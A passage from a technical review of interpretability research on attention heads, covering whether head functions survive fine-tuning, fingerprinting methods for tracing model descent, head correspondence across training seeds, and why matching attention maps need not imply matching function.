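Later work has compared attention with other parts of the model. *DeformAr*, a 2025 study of named-entity recognition, calculates the same cosine for each head and adds one for its query, key and value weights. Comparing raw weights makes sense here because the fine-tuned model inherits the original's coordinates. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared several BERT models with one another. After fine-tuning, the distance between their internal vectors in layers 7 to 12 reached 0.12, twice the earlier maximum, while the distance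 between their attention weights mostly stayed between 0.0002 and 0.0004. This suggests that fine-tuning affected attention less, because the first distance doubled while the second hardly changed. The two distances have different scales, so the difference in their sizes means little.

### Retrieval heads in models and their descendants

Another approach is to follow a specific job that some heads do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information from a long text into the model's answer. They inserted a sentence, called the needle, into unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. As the model generated its answer, they counted a token as copied by a head if the head's largest attention weight fell on that same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is

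score(h) = |g ∩ k|/|k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies 7 of 10 needle tokens scores 0.7. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified in each model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this score to find retrieval heads.

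Wu and colleagues then compared base models with versions that had been trained further, including Llama-2-7B after continual pre-training on longer texts and the chat version of Qwen1.5-14B. The correlation was above 0.8 between the scores of a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between those of models from different families. Wu and colleagues attributed the low correlation to different pre-training recipes.

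The high correlation is good evidence that retrieval heads keep their function, because head numbers correspond between a model and its descendant. The low correlation doesn't show that different recipes produce different retrieval heads. Like the comparison with the RoBERTa model trained from scratch, it pairs heads by number across independently trained models, where the numbers need not correspond.

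The correlation between a model and its descendant also depends mostly on the strongest heads. Between 45% and 73% of a model's heads scored 0, so a few high scores account for most of the variation. Many weaker retrieval heads could change without lowering the correlation much.

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect, so the strongest heads contributed to retrieval as well as keeping similar scores.

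### Translation heads after further training

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found more change in another descendant of Llama-2-7B. They prompted the model to translate single words, such as "cloud" from English to Chinese. In a second set of prompts, they replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing", which removed the instruction to translate.

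They measured each head's importance with path patching. They ran the model on the translation prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the "Nothing" prompt, and measured how much the model's score for the correct Chinese word changed. A head counted as important if the score changed by more than 1%.

Fewer than 5% of the heads in the original model met this standard, and most of those were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. The important heads for two language pairs overlapped by more than 60% if the pairs shared a source or target language. Translation accuracy fell sharply when Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed the most important heads, but changed by no more than 2% when they removed random ones.

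They then trained the original model further in two ways. Continual pre-training on 1 billion tokens from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, markedly shifted the heads important for English-to-Chinese translation, but supervised fine-tuning on human translations changed them little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues concluded that continual pre-training changes the model's core ability to translate, while fine-tuning makes more local adjustments.

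The evidence for this contrast is two heatmaps for one translation direction. The paper doesn't report how much the important heads overlap before and after training, although it reports such figures for different language pairs. The fine-tuning set was also probably much smaller than 1 billion tokens, so the difference could come from the amount of training as well as the kind.

Another experiment shows that fine-tuning only the heads identified as important beforehand can be effective. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained just these heads, about 4% of the model's parameters, and the model scored 21.3 on Chinese-to-English translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Training the same number of parameters in random components gave 16.9, and training all parameters gave 20.4.

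Retrieval heads and translation heads thus seem to respond differently to continual pre-training, although both studies started from Llama-2-7B. One possible reason is that training on multilingual text changes how a model translates more than training on long texts changes how it copies. The studies also used different measures. A head can lose importance because another component now supplies the same information, even if the head's attention map hasn't changed. Calculating retrieval scores and running path patching on both descendants would help separate these explanations.

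### How AttnDiff compares attention

In AttnDiff, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the translation study) look for signs of shared descent in how a model's attention changes when one word of a prompt changes. They wrote 60 pairs of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. The prompts in each pair differ by one word that reverses the meaning, as in "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect".

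For each head, they subtract the attention map of the original prompt, A, from the map of the edited one, Ã:

ΔA = Ã − A

They then calculate the three largest singular values of ΔA. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column by one row, and the singular values measure the strength of these patterns. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each prompt pair gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 singular values. The model's fingerprint is a table of these values with one row for each of the 60 pairs, and CKA compares the fingerprints of two models.

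The fingerprint reflects how much attention moves and how simple the pattern of movement is, but not which tokens gain or lose attention. Suppose changing a word in a four-token prompt moves 0.2 of the last token's attention from the second token to the third, with no other effect. The only nonzero row of ΔA is (0, −0.2, 0.2, 0), so the largest singular value is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 and the others are 0. Moving the same amount from the third token to the first would give identical singular values.

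Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models derived from it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with ordinary attention maps instead of the differences.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Further training tokens | AttnDiff | Ordinary maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9989 | 0.9958 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9986 | 0.9944 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9985 | 0.9931 |
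| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9963 | 0.9914 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.9890 | 0.5134 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9856 | 0.2902 |

In the same experiment, eight unrelated models scored between 0.04 and 0.23 with AttnDiff. The highest score, for Llama-3-8B, is the one exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that unrelated families stay below 0.22. With ordinary maps, the unrelated models scored between 0.25 and 0.48. On these maps, Llemma resembled Llama-2-7B less than the unrelated MPT-7B did (0.29 against 0.46), so they no longer revealed its descent.

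These results suggest that extensive further training can change attention considerably while preserving how strongly it reacts to a changed word. The comparison doesn't show how much training this takes, because the two models with the most training also specialise in code and mathematics.

The reactions changed more on some subjects than others. CodeLlama's similarity to Llama-2-7B was 0.99 over all subjects but 0.91 on prompts about safety, its lowest score. Averaging over many subjects makes descent easier to recognise but can hide a larger change on one of them.

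Unrelated models looked much more alike with 15 or fewer prompt pairs than with 60, as expected, because chance CKA scores are higher in small samples. A further control would be to shuffle the prompt pairs for one model and recalculate the score, as Gröger and colleagues did for other representations.

### Errors in separating descendants from unrelated models

Zhang and colleagues classify a model as a descendant if its score is above a cut-off. They tested several cut-offs on 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a cut-off of 0.25, they identified every descendant but also flagged 8 of the unrelated models, so 81.8% of the flagged models were descendants.

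A cut-off of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the 36 descendants. The number missed follows from the absence of false alarms and the reported F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of descendants caught with the share of flagged models that are real descendants.

This conflicts with the paper's other results. In the tables it lists as the source of the 36 descendants, every Llama-2-7B descendant scores at least 0.98, so a cut-off of 0.90 should have caught all of them. Either some figures are wrong or the classification test used a different procedure. Until this is resolved, the near-perfect scores in the tables can't be relied on to estimate the method's error rate.

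### FuseLLM and the problem of imitation

FuseLLM-7B is a useful test of whether AttnDiff detects inherited weights or other kinds of similarity. Its developers combined Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT by training it to imitate their output probabilities, rather than by mixing the weights of all three. Comparing weights directly gives scores of 0.9997 for Llama-2, 0.0194 for OpenLLaMA and 0.0000 for MPT, which suggests that FuseLLM's weights come from Llama-2 alone.

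AttnDiff gives FuseLLM similarity scores of 0.9962 with Llama-2, 0.7953 with OpenLLaMA and 0.7851 with MPT. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower two scores as a success because the method still finds substantial similarity to the models that FuseLLM imitated. But the scores support this interpretation only if the original models were much less similar to one another.

In the experiment with ordinary and differential maps, unmodified Llama-2 and MPT scored only 0.2193 with AttnDiff. If both experiments used the same models, prompts and procedure, the geometry of CKA means that learning from MPT's outputs could not have raised the similarity to the reported 0.79.

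CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle. FuseLLM's CKA of 0.9962 with Llama-2 corresponds to about 5°, and its CKA of 0.7851 with MPT corresponds to about 38°. The angle between Llama-2 and MPT can't be larger than the sum of these, about 43°, so their CKA must be at least 0.73. The reported score of 0.2193, or about 77°, is inconsistent with this bound.

| If this score is correct | Then this must also hold |
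|---|---|
| FuseLLM and MPT: 0.7851 | Llama-2 and MPT score at least 0.73 |
| Llama-2 and MPT: 0.2193 | FuseLLM and MPT score at most 0.30 |

Both rows assume that FuseLLM's score with Llama-2 is correct. In the first case, two unrelated models score far above the 0.25 cut-off, so imitation need not have added much. In the second, imitation did little to make FuseLLM's reactions resemble MPT's. The same calculation for OpenLLaMA gives a score of at least 0.74 with unmodified Llama-2, although the two were trained separately.

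The FuseLLM result therefore can't show whether imitation transfers attention behaviour. A better test would score all the unmodified models against one another on the same prompts, and include a copy of Llama-2 trained for just as long on the same text without imitating the other models. If only the imitating model moved closer to MPT, the method would be detecting the influence of other models' outputs, so a high score alone wouldn't establish that one model inherited another's weights.

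### Evidence from the weights

Other methods test for common descent using the weights, without running the models. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which uses the singular values of two products in each layer, W_Q·W_Kᵀ and W_V·W_O. These products don't depend on the basis of a head's queries, keys and values. Rotating the residual stream changes the products but not their singular values, so GhostSpec can compare independently trained models without first aligning their coordinates.

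The method keeps only the largest singular values of each product, scales them to between 0 and 1, and measures the average squared difference between layers. If the models have different depths, it finds the best match between their layers while keeping them in order. An S-shaped function then converts the distance into a similarity score. The maximum score in the published comparisons is about 0.98.

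| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Weights compared directly | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with its weights reordered | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llemma-7B | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (unrelated) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OPT-6.7B (unrelated) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The first row shows why invariance matters. Reordering the weights doesn't change what the model computes, but direct comparison gives only 0.39. GhostSpec also recognises Llemma's descent more clearly than direct comparison does.

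The score for OPT is less reassuring because it lies almost on the boundary between related and unrelated models. Wang and colleagues set that boundary at a particular distance, which the conversion function turns into a similarity of 0.50. The best F1 score on their 55 pairs of models was 0.987, but this used the cut-off that worked best for those same pairs, so the score could be lower on new pairs.

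GhostSpec works on whole layers, so it can't show which heads have changed. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ for a layer is the sum of the products for its heads, and its singular values describe only the sum. Wang and colleagues use the large singular values, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. The method is therefore good at recognising descent but poor at detecting what fine-tuning changed.

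Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use even less information. They calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each attention matrix and track how it varies from layer to layer. They report that this profile stays stable through extensive continued training. But shuffling the numbers in a matrix would destroy the head's attention pattern without changing the standard deviation, so the profile doesn't show what the heads do.

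Yoon and colleagues also used such profiles to allege that one company derived a released model from another company's open model. Similar profiles can't establish this without evidence of how often independently trained models have them. The most useful controls would be models trained from different random initialisations with the same architecture and training settings, because both could affect the spread of the weights.

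### Head numbers as evidence of descent

Head numbers are arbitrary between independently trained models, so a stricter test is possible. A researcher can pair the heads of two models by number, calculate their average similarity, then shuffle the heads of one model within each layer and recalculate. The original order should usually give a higher average than a shuffled one if the models share starting weights, but shuffled orders should often give a higher average if the models are independent.

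In the earlier example with three heads per model, pairing the heads by number gives similarities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70, an average of 0.70. One of the six possible orders does better, averaging 0.72. If every order is equally likely, the chance that pairing by number ranks first or second is 2/6, or 0.33. The example therefore gives no good evidence of shared descent, although the average similarity is fairly high.

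With more heads, the test can be much more decisive. For m random shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the original order, the probability under independence is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

If the original order beats all 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. This approach doesn't require a collection of unrelated models to set a cut-off. Similar training data alone shouldn't produce a low p, because it wouldn't cause matching heads to have the same index. In models with grouped-query attention, the shuffles have to keep each group's heads together.

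A low value doesn't establish which model came first, or whether either derives from the other's finished weights. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B started from the same untrained weights as the official run, so comparing the two could produce a low value even though neither model continues the other.

### Descent and equal function

A method that recognises descent has to ignore many of the changes that further training makes. Vicuna is a chat model and WizardMath specialises in mathematics, yet both score above 0.998 with Llama-2-7B on AttnDiff. Such high scores are useful for tracing the models' origin, but we can't infer from them that two models behave the same way.

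Developers made Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B by removing most of Llama-2-7B's parameters and training the remaining model further. It scores 0.9938 on AttnDiff, higher than the full-size model Llemma. The score can't mean that every head kept its function, because many of the original heads no longer exist.

In the translation study, the important heads shifted markedly after 1 billion tokens, while Chinese-LLaMA-2 still scored 0.9963 on AttnDiff after 13 billion. These results don't conflict, since they come from different models. But neither can substitute for the other, because AttnDiff combines reactions from all heads, whereas the translation study's path patching measures how much each head contributes to one task.

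Nor does a lack of shared descent imply different functions, since independently trained models could still develop heads with the same roles.

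## Heads in independently trained models

To find out whether separately trained models develop the same heads, researchers need training runs that differ only in their random choices. Otherwise, differences in architecture or data could explain any mismatch. The answer also depends on what counts as the same head, since a head's number in one run doesn't identify the matching head in another.

### Five ways in which heads can correspond

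Trott distinguishes five ways that heads, or whole circuits, can correspond between models. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by features such as their connections and the genes they express, even though no two brains are identical.

| Correspondence | Two heads correspond if they | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | pass the same test of what they do | present in models of many sizes |
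| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | similar timing across models |
| Positional | are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | similar relative depth |
| Relational | connect to other components in similar ways | work with an earlier previous-token head |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight space | no study that Trott knows of |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for saying that two heads do the same thing. Other kinds of correspondence can make the claim more convincing. For example, two heads that pass the same functional test are more likely to be the same mechanism if they also appear at the same point in training.

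One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model directly, so nobody would need to generalise from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the circuits in different models resemble one another.

### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints of each run, Trott measured how much every head attended to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories and kept the highest score.

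In nearly every run, this score rose sharply at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. The average correlation between the curves of two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

Two curves that both rise once will always have a fairly high correlation, but 0.99 is still informative. If one score jumps from 0 to 1 after the eleventh of 16 checkpoints and another does so after the twelfth, their correlation is only 0.86. Runs of the same size therefore seem to change at nearly the same checkpoint. However, Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head could form hundreds of steps earlier in one run than in another without the checkpoints showing the difference.

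Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. Part of this difference could come from taking the highest score in each model, since Pythia-14M has only 24 heads to choose from and Pythia-410M has 384. If the scores in both models followed the same normal distribution, the highest of 24 would be about 2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 384 about 3.

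The position of these heads varied more than their timing. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across all the models, later layers attended less to the previous token on average, with some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

The timing result is also more robust to the choice of measure. When Trott repeated the analysis with a score that divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings about timing stayed the same but those about position changed.

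Neither score measures what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott describes the test as purely behavioural and considers a head that always attends to the previous token a good candidate for this function.

### Heads that help to distinguish word meanings

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies a more specific task, disambiguating nouns with more than one meaning. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The heads of interest attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, here "marinated" or "friendly".

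To measure how well a model distinguishes a noun's meanings, the study compared the model's internal vectors for the same noun in two sentences. It then calculated how well the distance between the vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Over 504 sentence pairs, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the main Pythia-14M model and 52% for Pythia-410M. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%.

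In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the clarifying word at about the time the model improved at the task. Head 2 finished with an average weight of 0.76 on that word. The clarifying word had always come directly before the noun, so Rivière and Trott also tried phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of".

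The two heads therefore follow different rules, which the original sentences can't distinguish. Head 2 behaves largely like a previous-token head. Head 1 is less tied to the previous token, but it is not a general head for resolving ambiguity. When a verb settled the meaning, as in "swung the bat", other heads, mostly in layer 6, attended to the verb.

Rivière and Trott then disabled the two heads by setting their query and key weights to zero. This makes all the attention scores equal, so the heads spread their attention evenly, but it leaves their value-output parts unchanged. Disabling these heads reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in layer 3 the same way. Averaged over training, the extra loss was about 21% of the intact model's performance. Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 2 did more later.

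The same experiment on six heads of Pythia-410M had a much smaller effect, and no effect in the layer that performed best. These heads may still matter, because other heads in the larger model may do overlapping work.

Rivière and Trott repeated the measurements of performance and attention on the nine other seeds of Pythia-14M, at all 154 checkpoints. The largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

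This variation is limited. If such heads were equally likely to form in any of the six layers, the chance that all nine runs would have them in the same two neighbouring layers would be about 1 in 4,000. The exact layer depends on the seed, but something about the architecture or the task seems to favour the middle of the model.

Rivière and Trott suggest that different runs may use different mechanisms to reach the same result. The change of layer alone is weak evidence for this, because the same mechanism could form one layer later. The seed comparison didn't include the "sort of" test or the ablations, which could have shown whether the heads follow the same rule and matter equally in each run.

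It also partly repeats Trott's result for previous-token heads. Both studies used the same nine runs of Pythia-14M, and the clarifying word in the original sentences was always the previous word. The strongest heads in the two studies could often be the same, so the studies' agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Stability from layer to layer

Bali and colleagues compared all the heads in a layer instead of looking for a particular type. They trained 12 small designs, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and feed-forward blocks or none. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters. They trained each design with each of two optimisers, giving 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each small configuration and 5 for each version of GPT-2 small, for a total of 1,210 models.

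They had ChatGPT write 100 unfinished texts of 15 to 80 tokens, in styles ranging from diary entries to computer code, and compared attention on these texts. For each configuration, they chose one run as the reference and calculated the best-match stability of each of its heads, searching for matches in the same layer of every other run.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer was also near the middle in the other 8- and 12-layer models, usually between 40% and 80% of the way through.

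Heads in layer 1 are more likely to be stable across runs because their input contains only token and position information. Later heads receive the output of layers that may already differ between runs. But these accumulated differences can't fully explain how stability varies by layer, because stability isn't lowest in the last layer.

Part of the dip could also come from searching in only one layer. If a type of head forms in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, as in Pythia-14M, a search within the same layer will often miss a head's counterpart. Bali and colleagues also searched across layers and describe finding "middle-layer dispersion", which is consistent with this explanation.

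### Similarity within a layer

Stability is also easier to achieve in layers where the heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues measured this resemblance by averaging the cosine similarity between each head and the heads in its own layer. The middle layers, which had the lowest stability, had the least similar heads and so the fewest easy matches.

A layer with lower stability can therefore have stronger evidence that its heads have specific counterparts. For example, a best match of 0.70 where the average similarity is 0.30 is more specific than a best match of 0.95 where the average is also 0.95.

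The dip therefore shows that attention maps in the middle layers are less alike between runs, but not necessarily that fewer heads there have a counterpart. Subtracting the average similarity between heads in different runs from the best-match score would help separate these two possibilities. One-to-one matching would also help, since best matching lets several heads share a partner.

### Depth and prompt length

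Bali and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Some growth is expected even if depth doesn't affect the stability of any layer, because the gap is a maximum minus a minimum. If each layer's stability were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for 2 layers, 2.1 for 4, 2.8 for 8 and 3.3 for 12.

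The least stable layer is consistently near the middle, which is better evidence of a real pattern because random variation wouldn't favour the middle. However, each configuration's most and least stable layers are based on comparisons with a single reference run, so an unusual reference run would affect all of them. GPT-2 small was also trained on different data from the other models, with 9 billion tokens instead of 2 billion, so comparing the models with 2, 4 and 8 layers is a cleaner test of depth.

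The gap was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8. Having more heads may make runs more alike, but it also gives each head twice as many possible matches.

To test the effect of prompt length, Bali and colleagues cut 20 texts of 50 words to between 5 and 40 words. Stability fell as the texts grew longer. This design controls for content unusually strictly. A token in these models can't attend to later ones, so the map for the first 5 words is exactly the top-left corner of the map for all 50, and any change in the score must come from the added rows. As with the idealised heads earlier, the score can change even if the heads' rules stay the same.

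### Weight decay

The two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, differ in how they treat the size of the weights. AdamW uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u

Here w is a weight, u is the update that Adam calculates, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay.

AdamW clearly increased stability in attention-only models of every depth. In models with feed-forward blocks, the increase was clear at 8 and 12 layers but small at 2 and 4. Prediction quality was nearly the same with either optimiser. Bali and colleagues conclude that a simple change in training could make circuits easier to find again in other models.

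But smaller query and key weights can also raise the similarity score without making the heads attend to the same tokens. Suppose a token can attend to two others, and its attention scores for them are 1 and 0 in one run but 0 and 1 in another. The attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27 in the first run and the reverse in the second, which gives a cosine of 0.65. Halving all the queries and keys divides the attention scores by four. The attention weights become 0.56 and 0.44 in the first run and the reverse in the second, and the cosine rises to 0.97, although the two heads still attend most to different tokens.

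It is unclear whether this happened in the trained models. Weight decay did reduce the size of the heads' outputs, and layers with smaller query weights tended to be more stable. Flatter attention would be the more likely explanation if similarity between unrelated heads rose as much as best-match stability did. If only the best matches improved, weight decay would seem to make runs develop more similar heads.

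The evidence on query weights is also weaker than it first appears. Bali and colleagues correlated query size with stability across the layers of each configuration, and 25 of the 26 correlations were negative. However, eight of the 26 came from 2-layer models, where a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. The other 18 were all negative, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

### Are unstable heads more important?

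Bali and colleagues also tested whether the heads that vary most between runs matter to the model's predictions. In the reference run, they set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much perplexity rose on the 100 texts. Within each layer, they calculated the correlation between a head's stability and this rise. A negative correlation means that removing less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more.

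The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative in later layers. Bali and colleagues conclude in the abstract that unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than other heads in the same layer. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026 and published the same abstract as the February preprint, but the accompanying lay summary limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

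That narrower claim fits the evidence better. With only 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. With 16 heads, the threshold is about 0.50. Repeating the ablations in all 50 runs would have given much more reliable estimates.

The paper also concludes that unstable heads matter more in later layers than in earlier ones. The correlations can't show this, because each is computed within a single layer. If removing any head in layer 2 raised perplexity by 10 and removing any head in layer 7 raised it by about 1, the correlation could still be more negative in layer 7.

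Redundancy could also produce a negative correlation. A head with several near-copies in its layer will probably find a close match in another run, and the copies may limit the harm from removing it. A head with a unique pattern is less likely to have a close match, and removing it may do more harm. Uniqueness would then explain both the head's importance and its instability. Comparing heads with similar levels of uniqueness would test this.

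### The residual stream

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the attention heads in every configuration. They suggest that this may explain how models with different attention patterns can produce similar predictions.

However, they compared attention heads using the cosine between maps and the residual stream using CKA, so a CKA of 0.90 and a best-match stability of 0.70 are not on the same scale.

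With only 100 texts, the CKA scores could also be high partly by chance, so they need a control, such as shuffling the texts for one model.

The residual stream may still be more stable. It carries information about the tokens themselves, which are the same for both models, and different heads can contribute similar information to it. Applying CKA to the combined output of each layer's heads would allow a fairer comparison.

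In a final analysis, Bali and colleagues described each head by the distances between its outputs for different texts, then plotted heads from all the architectures together in two dimensions. The heads clustered by relative depth, from which Bali and colleagues infer that a head's role depends more on its relative depth than on the architecture. But heads at similar depths read similar information from the residual stream, so their outputs could group the texts in similar ways even if the heads have different roles.

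### A common repertoire of patterns

Models may also share a set of attention patterns even when not every head in one has a counterpart in another. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They trained an image model called AP-MAE on attention maps from the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of language models for computer code.

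Katzy and colleagues treated each map of 256 by 256 tokens as a greyscale image and divided it into squares of 32 by 32. They trained AP-MAE to reconstruct half the squares from the other half. They first took the logarithm of the attention weights so that a few tokens with very high attention wouldn't dominate. Without this step, the reconstructions failed.

They trained a separate image model for each of the three language model sizes, then tested each image model on attention maps from all three sizes. The table gives the average reconstruction loss, multiplied by 1,000.

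| Image model trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Katzy and colleagues describe the added loss on unseen language models as minimal. That is reasonable for the two smaller sizes, where the loss was 7% and 9% higher than that of the image model trained on that size. When one of the two sizes was 15B, the loss was 22% to 40% higher. They note that the differences were often within one standard deviation, but the standard deviation measures how much the loss varies between maps rather than the uncertainty in the average.

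The result supports the view that StarCoder2 models share some of their attention patterns, at least on Java code. The result may not be specific to that family, because AP-MAE might reconstruct maps from almost any transformer reasonably well if it had learned only common features, such as diagonals and vertical stripes. Testing AP-MAE on an untrained StarCoder2 model and on an unrelated family would show how much of the shared structure comes from training.

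Katzy and colleagues used AP-MAE to group attention maps with similar patterns. They grouped each head's maps separately because there were up to 211 million maps for one model. The groups show how varied a head's attention is, and some heads had many more patterns than others, especially in the 7B model. However, a group from one model has no defined counterpart in another, so AP-MAE also doesn't identify matching heads.

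Some patterns depended on the input. When Katzy and colleagues gave the models random tokens instead of code, few clear structures remained, and a pattern of repeated squares seen on real code disappeared. They suggest these squares may indicate meaningful computation, but this needs a direct test.

### Removing heads with informative patterns

Katzy and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge from each head's pattern whether the model would predict the right code. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to about 70%, on data where half the predictions were correct. They then zeroed the outputs of the heads whose patterns had influenced the classifier most.

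For each task, they tried this on 1,000 predictions that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. The largest gain was in predicting the end of a line with the 15B model, where removing a few heads gave 271 more correct predictions overall. The paper's abstract reports this as a 13.6% improvement, which is 271 out of 2,000. The largest gain for predicting text strings was 112, with the 3B model.

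These figures don't show how removing the heads would affect accuracy in normal use, where the model may be right more than half the time. Suppose the gain of 271 came from correcting 321 of the 1,000 errors and spoiling 50 of the 1,000 correct predictions. A model that was normally right 90% of the time would make 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. At the same rates, removing the heads would correct about 32 of these errors but spoil about 45 of the 900 correct predictions, so accuracy would fall.

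Removing too many of the selected heads made the model suddenly lose every correct prediction and gain no new ones. For text strings, this happened in the 3B model after removing 100 of its 720 heads if their patterns were linked to wrong predictions, and 200 if they were linked to right ones. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline. The patterns therefore helped locate heads that the model relies on, but did not explain what those heads do.

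### Comparisons at larger scales

Pythia-410M is the largest model in these controlled seed comparisons, and only Trott's test of previous-token attention covers all nine of its seeds. Bali and colleagues' comparison of whole layers goes up to GPT-2 small, with five runs for each optimiser. The StarCoder2 models are much larger, but there is only one of each size, so differences between them could come from size as well as chance.

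Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, compared three separately released models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve finding facts in US companies' annual reports. For each model and task, they ranked the retrieval heads, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

Within each model, removing the heads selected for one task often harmed performance on others, which suggests that the tasks share many heads. But the three models differed in which tasks' heads were most harmful to remove. Since the models are not repeated runs of the same design, these differences could come from their architecture, training data or instruction tuning, as well as from their random starting weights.

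## Why similar maps need not mean similar function

Researchers usually compare attention maps to find out whether two heads have the same function, but maps alone can't establish this. A map doesn't show what information a head passes on, so two heads with the same map can have opposite effects. Two heads with different maps can also have the same effect, because different mixtures of tokens can add up to the same result.

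### Two heads that attend to the same name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Suppose two heads read it, and at the last token both give 0.9 of their attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to the first token, whose value is zero. With full attention on "Mary", the value-output part of head 1 would raise the logit of "Mary" by 2, and that of head 2 would lower it by 2. (A logit is the model's score for a possible next token before the final softmax.) If "Mary" and "John" start with equal logits and we ignore all other words, the heads have these effects:

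| | Attention to "Mary" | Change in logit | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Head 1 only | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.86 |
| Head 2 only | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.14 |

Any score that compares maps cell by cell would rate these two rows as identical.

GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like this one. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56. They then replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with unrelated names. This greatly reduced the difference for three heads, which they called name movers, and greatly increased it for two others, which they called negative name movers. They report that the two kinds have the same properties, except that negative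 name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To check the direction of the effect, they calculated what each head would add to the output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the output, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later classified all five heads the same way from their weights. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still lists these roles, along with the hypothesis that the negative heads guard against overconfident errors.

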